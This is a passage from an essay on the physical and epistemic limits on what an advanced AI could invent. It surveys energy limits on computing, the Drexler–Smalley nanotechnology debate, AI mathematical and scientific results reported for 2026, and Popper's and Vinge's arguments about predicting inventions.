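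Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach the Landauer limit. A bit held in place by only *kT* ln 2 of energy would keep flipping at random, so a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times more. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between their transistors. With both included, Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five. That is about 340 times better than the Vera Rubin data center. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the recent rate of improvement as roughly 40% a year, and at that rate chips would reach the ceiling in about 17 years. Even then, a machine with a million times more physical compute than the data center would need about 3,000 times more power.

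There may be a way around this, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) mentions such reversible computers as one way to get closer to the fundamental limits, but points out that computing faster takes more energy. A computer could reach Landauer's limit only by working infinitely slowly.

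Cooling the computer doesn't help, at least on Earth. At 0.015 kelvin, erasing a bit releases 20,000 times less heat than at room temperature. But *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) notes that a refrigerator then has to pump that heat back up to 300 kelvin. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total energy per bit would be exactly *kT* ln 2 at room temperature, the same as without cooling.

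Some technologies have far less room to improve than computing, while data storage has even more. The table compares some of today's best results with rounded values for the limits.

| Technology | Best today | Limit | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cell with one absorbing material (silicon) | 28.3% | 33.7% | 1.2 times |
| Solar cell with silicon and perovskite | 35.5% | 43% | 1.2 times |
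| Gas-fired power station | 64% | 85% | 1.3 times |
| Exhaust speed of a hydrogen-oxygen rocket | 4.5 km/s | 5.2 km/s | 1.2 times |
| Strength of a commercially sold fibre | 8 GPa | 130 GPa | 16 times |
| Speed of a spacecraft | 192 km/s | 300,000 km/s | 1,600 times |
| Energy per four-bit operation | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 8,000 to 800,000 times |
| Data stored per cubic centimetre | 10¹⁴ bits | at least 3 × 10²¹ bits | at least 30 million times |

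The Chinese manufacturer Longi holds both solar records. *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (Bellini, 2026) reports the first, and *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (pv Europe, 2026) reports the second and gives both limits. A cell with one absorbing material wastes every photon that has too little energy to free an electron, and turns the excess energy of the others into heat. Adding a second material reduces both losses, which raises the limit from 33.7% to 43%. An ideal stack of infinitely many materials under concentrated sunlight would reach about 87%.

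So the lower limits apply only to particular designs, and an inventor can get past them by changing the design. The energy released by burning hydrogen limits a rocket's exhaust speed to 5.2 km/s, for example, but electric thrusters already expel gas several times faster. The higher limits are much harder to escape. No heat engine, whatever its design, can convert more than 1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot of its heat into work, which is 85% for gas at 1,600 °C and surroundings at 15 °C. An ASI could make power stations cheaper or run them hotter, but it could not double their efficiency.

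The gaps are widest where performance depends on controlling very small structures. Commercial fibres break at tiny flaws, while a flawless sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, withstands about 130 gigapascals. In 2018 a team at Tsinghua University made bundles of carbon nanotubes, a few centimetres long, that withstood more than 80 gigapascals. For storage, the figure of 10¹⁴ bits comes from a two-terabyte memory card, and the higher one from DNA, which holds two bits per pair of bases. DNA shows only that this density is possible. The Bekenstein bound, the theoretical maximum on Genewein and colleagues' list of limits, allows about 10⁴² bits for a kilogram of matter in a litre of space, but nobody knows how to build a memory that comes close.

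### New forces at ordinary energies

All these limits assume the laws of physics known today. An engineer in 1890 who calculated the most energy a kilogram of fuel could release would have been wrong by a factor of millions, because nobody knew about nuclear energy. The physicist Sean Carroll thinks a surprise of this kind is now very unlikely. He argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists have a complete account of the particles and forces behind everyday phenomena. This account, the Core Theory, combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for all but the strongest gravitational fields.

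"Everyday" is used broadly here, to cover everything that involves less than a billion electronvolts per particle. A chemical bond involves a few electronvolts, and the fusion of two hydrogen nuclei in a reactor releases about 18 million. Particle colliders have tested the theory up to about 100 billion electronvolts.

The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which means that it comes with its own range of validity, whereas physicists had to find out by experiment where Newton's law of gravity fails. Undiscovered physics at high energies can affect what happens at low energies, but the effects shrink rapidly as the energy falls, typically in proportion to the square of the energy. If unknown physics begins at 100 billion electronvolts, its effect on a chemical reaction at 10 electronvolts would be around one part in 10²⁰.

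There could still be particles or forces that nobody has noticed. But if an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, the equations describing that collision also imply that an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate and produce the particle. Colliders should therefore already have made any such particle that is light enough. Measurements at CERN in the 1990s ruled out unknown particles lighter than about 40 billion electronvolts that interact with matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. This limit is very strict, because only about one of the roughly 10²¹ neutrinos that pass through a person in a lifetime hits an atom. Heavier particles might exist, but if they were common, astronomers would have noticed their gravity.

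A new force could also be too weak to detect between single particles and still add up in large objects, as gravity does. Experiments show that any such force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. At a range of a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

According to Carroll, the last discovery in fundamental physics that anyone put to practical use was arguably the pion, a short-lived particle found in 1947. He expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future, because newly discovered particles either decay almost at once or hardly interact with anything. Even quantum computers rely on laws that physicists have known for well over half a century.

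Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) raises the objection that leading thinkers in many periods, from the ancient Greeks to the physicists after Newton, could have said the same. I think the comparison with 1890 is weaker than it looks, because physicists then couldn't explain why the Sun shines or why hot gases emit particular colours, both everyday phenomena. Today's major puzzles, such as dark matter and the origin of the universe, concern things that have no noticeable effect on ordinary objects. Carroll also lists ways he could be wrong. For instance, a force might depend on how the particles in an object are arranged, so that a brain produced it and a melon did not, though he sees little reason to expect this.

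For an inventor, a larger gap in the argument is that it covers only the particles already around us, not those someone might manufacture. Some theories that unify the forces predict magnetic monopoles, stable particles that could make protons decay and so turn ordinary matter into energy. Monopoles would be enormously useful if they exist, but under these theories each would have a mass of around 10²⁵ electronvolts, a trillion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. New fundamental physics could therefore still lead to new technology, but a machine would probably need huge instruments as well as more thought to find it.

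### More is different

Someone could know all the relevant laws without knowing what they imply. The physicist Philip Anderson argued this in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and "reconstruct the universe". Large collections of particles have properties that make no sense for a few particles, and scientists need new concepts to describe them.

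Anderson's first example is ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The fundamental laws don't favour either side of the base, and the nitrogen atom passes through it and back about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule has no top. A similar molecule with phosphorus in place of nitrogen turns inside out ten times more slowly. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image. Physicists call this broken symmetry, because the laws are still symmetrical but for practical purposes a large molecule has a fixed left- or right-handed shape.

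Superconductivity is a more dramatic case of broken symmetry. Anderson pointed out that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. They also knew that it existed, because a Dutch laboratory had found it by accident in 1911. A future machine might discover new effects of this kind, which follow from known laws. Carroll's argument doesn't rule them out, and there are many possible materials to search. Eighty elements have stable forms, and there are about 1.6 million ways to choose four of them, before deciding on their proportions or how to arrange the atoms.

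Theorists can also predict such effects before anyone observes them. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a student who had attended Anderson's lectures at Cambridge, calculated that a current should flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating layer, even with no voltage. Anderson and John Rowell observed the effect within a year, and many quantum computers now depend on it. Theorists also predicted topological insulators, which conduct electricity only at their edges or surfaces, shortly before experimenters made them in 2007. In both cases the theorists started from a concept that earlier experiments had helped to establish. A better mind might find many more consequences of such concepts, even where they are too hard to calculate from the basic equations.

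### Designing what nobody can build yet

A different approach is to avoid unpredictable effects, which the engineer Eric Drexler calls exploratory engineering. The designer chooses a device that nobody has the tools to build, and uses only materials and effects that established physics describes reliably. Each part must have a large safety margin, so that errors in the calculation don't matter. An ordinary engineer would consider the result clumsy and wasteful, but if the design survives every check that the designer and the critics can think of, it gives a lower limit on what is possible, since a real device could only be better. The design doesn't show when anyone will build the device or how they will make the parts.

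The great success of this method is spaceflight. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation for how fast a rocket can go. A rocket of mass *m* that expels a little gas at speed *v*ₑ gains speed in proportion to the share of its mass that it loses, so d*v* = −*v*ₑ d*m*/*m*. Adding up these gains as the mass falls from *m*₀ to *m*₁ gives

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

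Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 km/s, so a gunpowder rocket would need to weigh 12,000 tonnes at launch for each tonne that reached orbit. Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which chemists could already produce in small amounts. Their exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s reduces the launch weight to about eight tonnes for each tonne that reaches orbit. That is hard but plausible, and dropping empty stages makes it easier.

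Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903, using physics that was already two centuries old, that spaceflight was possible. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and Sputnik reached orbit in 1957. Tsiolkovsky could not have worked out the pumps, the guidance systems or the cost by the same method. People also remember his example because it succeeded, so it doesn't tell us how often careful designs of this kind turn out to be wrong.

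### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler applied the method to manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in much more detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines that build objects by bringing reactive molecules together at precisely chosen positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and the chemist can only influence which reactions are likely. In Drexler's design, a stiff arm about 100 nanometres long holds a molecule and presses it against the right spot on the workpiece, where it bonds.

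Heat makes everything at this scale vibrate, so the arm has to be stiff enough to hit its target. The typical displacement of an arm with stiffness *k*ₛ is √(*kT*/*k*ₛ), or about 0.02 nanometres for a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm would very rarely reach the wrong one. Small machines can also move back and forth very fast because the distances are so short. Drexler calculated that a system of such devices could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. With that kind of control, manufacturers could approach the limits on strength and data storage.

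Living cells show that programmable molecular machines can build other molecular machines. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a molecule and joins amino acids in the specified order. In bacteria it adds up to about 20 a second and makes a mistake only once in several thousand. This is only partial proof that machines could build a rigid material like diamond piece by piece, because ribosomes work in water and make flexible chains that fold up by themselves, and no organism builds diamond that way.

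The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. He made two objections in 2001. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms around the site, so a machine that controlled all of them would need a dozen fingers, which would be too fat to fit because they are made of atoms themselves. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

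Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes and enzymes control where reactions happen without them. His machines would hold a whole molecule and guide it to the site, and the ordinary chemistry of the reaction would determine how the surrounding atoms moved. The two men debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said it would need water and could make only the sorts of things that living organisms make. Without something like an enzyme, he argued, pushing two molecules together does not usually produce the intended reaction. Drexler replied that chemists know reactions that work without water or enzymes, and that his machines would need only a few reliable ones.

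Smalley's "fat fingers" argument is a good objection to a machine that can put any atom anywhere, but Drexler's proposal requires much less than that. His opponents' stronger objection was that he hadn't identified a full set of reactions that would work. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle proposed such a set for building diamond, with nine molecular tools and 65 sequences of reactions. They checked it with density functional theory, which can be inaccurate enough to predict the wrong reaction. The comparison with Tsiolkovsky fails here because his safety margin was easy to calculate from a single equation, while Drexler's depends on the details of thousands of reactions.

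The US National Research Council's 2006 review of molecular manufacturing, requested by Congress, still seems fair. Its committee didn't rule the technology out, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiency such systems would eventually achieve, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

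Experimenters have since made real but narrow progress. In 2003 a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put it back by mechanical force alone. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described an 11-qubit processor made by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon with nearly atomic precision. Other laboratories design proteins and strands of DNA that assemble themselves into complicated shapes, which is closer to how cells work. As of 2026 nobody has reported a machine that can build a wide range of solid objects atom by atom, let alone copies of itself. Speed is one obstacle. At one atom a second, a microscope tip would need 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to assemble a gram of diamond, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Drexler's plan therefore depends on enormous numbers of arms, which the first arms would have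 to build.

### Whether everything permitted is achievable

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from a 2009 essay on the future of humanity, holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease. It implies that if molecular manufacturing is possible and those efforts continue, someone will eventually develop it. The conjecture sets no deadline, so it is compatible with waiting a million years. It is also hard to test, because a missing technology might be impossible or might only be late.

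David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity*, arguing that any physical transformation the laws of nature don't forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge. If no amount of knowledge could ever bring about some transformation, he reasons, that would be a regularity in nature, and the regularity would itself be a law forbidding the transformation.

Deutsch's argument relies on a broad meaning of "forbidden". Genewein and colleagues, who cite him, caution that not every logically possible arrangement of matter can arise in a finite space or with finite energy. Even the arrangements that can arise take time and materials to build. Deutsch could reply that a shortage of energy is also a consequence of physical law. If so, his claim holds, but checking that no known law rules out a particular technology isn't enough to show that it is achievable.

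"Given the right knowledge" has a similar problem, because the knowledge can be out of reach even when the laws of physics allow the technology. For example, no law of physics forbids a device that opens a lock with a 256-bit key, and anyone who has the key, which fits on one line of a page, can easily build one. Finding the key by trying every possibility, on an ordinary computer that erases one bit per guess, would take at least 2²⁵⁶ × *kT* ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules at room temperature. The Sun will release only about 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime.

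## What machines have discovered so far

Extra computing power should help soonest in mathematics, because proofs are easier to check than to find and the work needs no laboratory. People may search for a proof for a century, and a computer can then check it in a day. A 256-bit key is a more extreme example, since finding one is hopeless but anyone with a candidate can test it instantly. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics faster than people ever had.

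### Mathematics

On 19 July, during the World Cup final, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space near any point. According to the conjecture, such a map must be reversible, so two points can never land in the same place. Claude's map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

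(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand.

Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) describes the small part humans played. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, gave it to the model. By the next morning someone had checked the answer in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The counterexample settles the question in three or more dimensions but leaves it open in two. It also explains very little. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thinks it mostly shows that there are a lot of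 polynomials, and Mathew said it would be nice to be able to tell a story about why it works.

In August, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an unreleased version of its model Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then wrote the papers with the model's help. By contrast, DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a solution can break down after a finite time in a version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid.

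On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers with results on 372 open problems, roughly 9% of the about 4,000 it had posed to an internal model. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

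The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per problem solved.

The most surprising result in the release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians knew that all the zeros in question lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that their real part is always 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Earlier mathematicians had ruled them out only in a thin region that keeps narrowing farther up the strip.

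The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The 7/8 result implies that the usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* is off by at most about *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would lower that bound to about *x*^(1/2). For primes below 10²⁴, the bounds are about 10²¹ and 10¹².

Six weeks later Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis, along with a generalised version. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that describes months of repeated work with the model under expert guidance. The proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled every file, looked for hidden assumptions and ran the proof through a second, independently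 written checker. All the checks had finished without errors by the day after the announcement. A version posted on 25 November is 76,000 lines long, more than 200 times shorter.

These successes were part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that, of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, 32 were resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Only about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems were counterexamples like the Jacobian one, compared with a quarter of human results.

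A model that solves one famous problem may still fail on others. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom started with the 652 problems still open in August on a public list of Paul Erdős's questions. They selected 68 for interest and difficulty, and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. That is a third of the success rate in OpenAI's release, though OpenAI chose its own problems and used a different model.

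### Answers, concepts and questions

All of these results answered questions that people had already asked, which was almost inevitable because the companies gave their models lists of open problems. The results therefore can't show whether a machine would have thought of those problems itself. In July, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that the questions machines come up with are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". He also doubted that AI could yet write a long and delicate proof, but that judgement was out of date within a few months.

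It is harder to say whether the answers contain new concepts. The 7/8 proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular properties, but its main contribution is making two existing methods work together. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

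So far this looks like recombination, at a very high level. That is compatible with the abstraction barrier, the suggestion that AI can combine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. But most good human mathematics would also look like recombination by this standard. The Riemann proof may also contain new ideas that nobody has identified yet. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long, but it leaves unproved thirteen statements that the central inequality depends on, and readers have to go back to the Lean files for those proofs.

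None of these discoveries is a technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly, by reducing the power of the logarithm in its running time from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, and ignoring constant factors, that saves about one step in three trillion. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was similarly impractical. Aaronson still expects some of the results to become useful once people understand the ideas behind them, as has often happened with pure mathematics.

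### Algorithms, networks and software flaws

Computer programs are closer to technology, because a better program is useful as soon as it passes its tests. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which is most of what an AI chip does. The school method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. If the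 method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger *n* × *n* matrices, the work grows as *n*^2.792 instead of *n*^2.807. Humans had already proved that an exponent of about 2.371 is possible, but only with methods that are useless at realistic sizes.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve circuits in its chips and to speed up one important step in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These are improvements to existing machines, and they are small compared with a factor of a million.

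The table of large networks that DeBardeleben describes, whose records were broken 192 times in 2026, is an even purer case of search with an instant check. The size of each network also has an upper limit. For example, if each point has at most three links, a starting point has at most three neighbours, and they lead to at most six more points. Such a network can therefore have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points if no two are more than two steps apart, and mathematicians have known one with exactly ten since the nineteenth century. Most records in the table are still far below their limits, which left room for some to be broken several times in one year. Each new network answers an existing question, and none needed a new kind of device.

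Being able to check results instantly doesn't guarantee fast progress. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey from August, looks for changes in the rate of discovery, regardless of whether AI was credited. Reports of software security flaws have risen steeply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026, and AI found at least 18 of those 39. But the survey found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms faster or better. For instance, the chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, and no gain in the record is credited to AI.

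The survey calls this a puzzle. People may have spent far more money looking for flaws, or laboratories may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Flaws may also be easier to find, because a large program has many of them and even a minor one counts as a discovery, while a record in a mature competition has to beat everything that thousands of people have already tried.

### Drugs, viruses and detectors

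In biology, somebody has to test a machine's answer on living things. The machine-designed drug that has got furthest is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. The company's software picked out a protein called TNIK as a likely driver of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then designed a molecule to block it. The company started the project in 2019 and had a candidate drug about 18 months later, after making fewer than 80 molecules.

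Testing has taken much longer. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, patients on the best dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average by the end, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 people, so chance may explain much of the difference. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well, which would bring testing to about nine years, compared with a year and a half for design.

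Rentosertib could matter a great deal to people with the disease, but it is not a new kind of technology. Drugs that block proteins in the same family as the one it blocks have been on sale since 2001. The more original step was linking this protein to the disease.

Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses using several AI agents that propose explanations, criticise one another's and rank them in a tournament. Biologists have tested some of its suggestions for new uses of old drugs, new drug targets and the spread of antibiotic resistance, though people chose which ones to test. In the most famous case, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA get into many different species of bacteria. Within two days, its top answer was that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. His team had reached the same conclusion after years of experiments but had not yet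 published it. Penadés later said the system had combined separate parts of the answer that were already in print. This resembles Swanson's discovery about fish oil, except that the confirming experiments had already been done.

In September 2025, a group at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported something closer to a new kind of technology. They used Evo, a model trained on DNA much as language models are trained on text, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses. These were the first complete, working genomes written by a machine. The designs draw on nature, since the group steered the model towards one well-known virus with only about 5,400 letters of DNA. The group could also test each design quickly, because a virus of this kind kills a dish of bacteria within hours.

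The clearest case in physics comes from Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, who reported in 2025 that a search program had found 50 layouts for gravitational-wave detectors that should outperform the best human designs. Some use arrangements of mirrors and lasers that surprised the experts. The program chose among known components with known behaviour, so this is another case of recombination. Nobody can be sure how well the layouts work until someone builds one, which would take many years and a great deal of money.

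### Materials predicted and materials made

The gap between what machines have proposed and what anyone has used is largest in materials science. In 2023 DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures and identified about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which supports the predictions but is only about 0.2% of the number of stable ones.

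In the same year, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed the measurements and concluded that the laboratory hadn't made any new material. Their main objection was that the calculations assume each element has its own fixed places in the crystal. In real crystals, two similar elements often swap places at random, which is called disorder. A compound can therefore look new in the calculations even though chemists have known its disordered form for decades.

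Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, starts with a property the user wants and generates a material to match. Given a target stiffness, it produced a design for an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The sample's stiffness was within about 20% of the target, which is good for a first attempt. But a later analysis found that the material was a disordered compound that chemists had first described in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

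The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Usefulness is the hardest of the three to predict. A battery material has to survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make by the tonne, and a calculation of stability doesn't test for either.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

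Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with a clear test of success and on open-ended ones. They are writing about whether AI can automate AI research, which most studies test with tasks that a computer can mark. When they had frontier agents do open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

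Machines seem to have done best where a computer can check the answer, and worst where somebody has to decide what would be worth having. However, one could reply that physical results lag by years in any case. The AI-made drug rentosertib took seven years to go from the start of the project to Phase 3. On the same schedule, a drug project that began with the models of late 2026 would reach Phase 3 in 2033. The shortage of AI-made drugs and materials is therefore some evidence about the models of 2019 to 2023, but very little evidence about the ones that proved the Riemann hypothesis.

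This reply is right about drugs, but it doesn't explain the rejected papers, because AI research mostly happens on computers and those agents had no clinical trial to wait for. It also doesn't explain the misidentified materials. The Berkeley laboratory made them within days, and the difficulty was in interpreting the measurements.

"Open-ended" tasks are of two kinds. Some have a clear but slow test. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) recounts a thought experiment by Terence Tao in which an AI has produced a cancer treatment that has passed its Phase 3 trial, although no human understands how the AI found it. The trial would do for the treatment roughly what Lean does for a proof, but it would take years. Other tasks, such as choosing a research question or judging whether a paper is any good, have no agreed test, even a slow one.

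If slowness is the main obstacle, AI should soon speed up the parts of physical science with quick tests, such as designing viruses, proteins and catalysts, and drugs should follow years later. If the lack of a test is the main obstacle, machines could go on answering people's questions for a long time without opening up new fields. The evidence to December 2026 doesn't show which is the main obstacle, partly because hardly anyone has asked the strongest models to do anything but answer questions. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests with newer models, one of the few ways to find out without waiting for a drug trial.

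## Predicting inventions that nobody has conceived

Repeating old tests on newer models will show what those models can do, but not what a machine with a million times more computing power would invent. The most interesting inventions would be ones that no one has thought of yet. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can predict such inventions, because anyone who could describe one would already have invented it.

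### Popper's argument and the wheel

Karl Popper used this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories like Marx's, which claim to foresee the course of history. History depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and Popper held that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, quotes Popper's preface: "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected the population to outgrow its food supply because he couldn't know what people would later learn about farming.

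Popper admitted that this line was not a proof, and he tried to supply one. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his conclusion that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. If a machine tries to work out today what it will discover next year, it has to go through the reasoning that leads to the discovery. If it finishes today, it has made the discovery today. A faster machine could still predict a slower mind's discoveries by making them first, but people couldn't do the same for a machine that thinks a million times faster than they do.

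In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre presents the argument as a story, which he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it was already inventing it.

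The wheel suits the argument unusually well because anyone who has a good description of a wheel needs little else to make one. Most inventions take far more work after someone has described them. Tsiolkovsky described a hydrogen-fuelled rocket in 1903, sixty years before a hydrogen-fuelled stage reached orbit. People can also describe a discovery before they know whether it is true. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964 and could sensibly discuss how likely it was to exist before they found it in 2012.

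So the argument counts against predicting the contents of discoveries that nobody has conceived, but not against every other kind of prediction. People can sometimes foresee what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" that go on exploding for weeks. Physicists had measured how much energy radioactive atoms release, but no one knew about neutrons or fission. By 1939 physicists had discovered fission, so Albert Einstein could warn President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type may thus be constructed", in a letter quoted in Nautilus' *Five Short Stories About the Life and Times of Ideas*.

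People can also predict rates and limits. Chip engineers planned around Moore's law for decades without knowing which inventions would keep it going. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines, which also applies to petrol engines and gas turbines that nobody had yet built. Popper accepted that his argument does not rule out some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. The accuracy of such forecasts has to be judged separately, from people's past record of making them.

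### Predicting the winner but not the moves

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made a similar claim about machines. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and called its arrival a singularity, after which "our models must be discarded". The idea came partly from writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of proposing a story about the first human with amplified intelligence to the editor John Campbell, who turned it down and told him that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

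Like Bostrom later, Vinge distinguished a better mind from one that is only faster. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after living the equivalent of a thousand years. But even Vinge did not treat everything beyond the singularity as unknowable. He predicted the pace of events, writing that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would likely happen in the next century.

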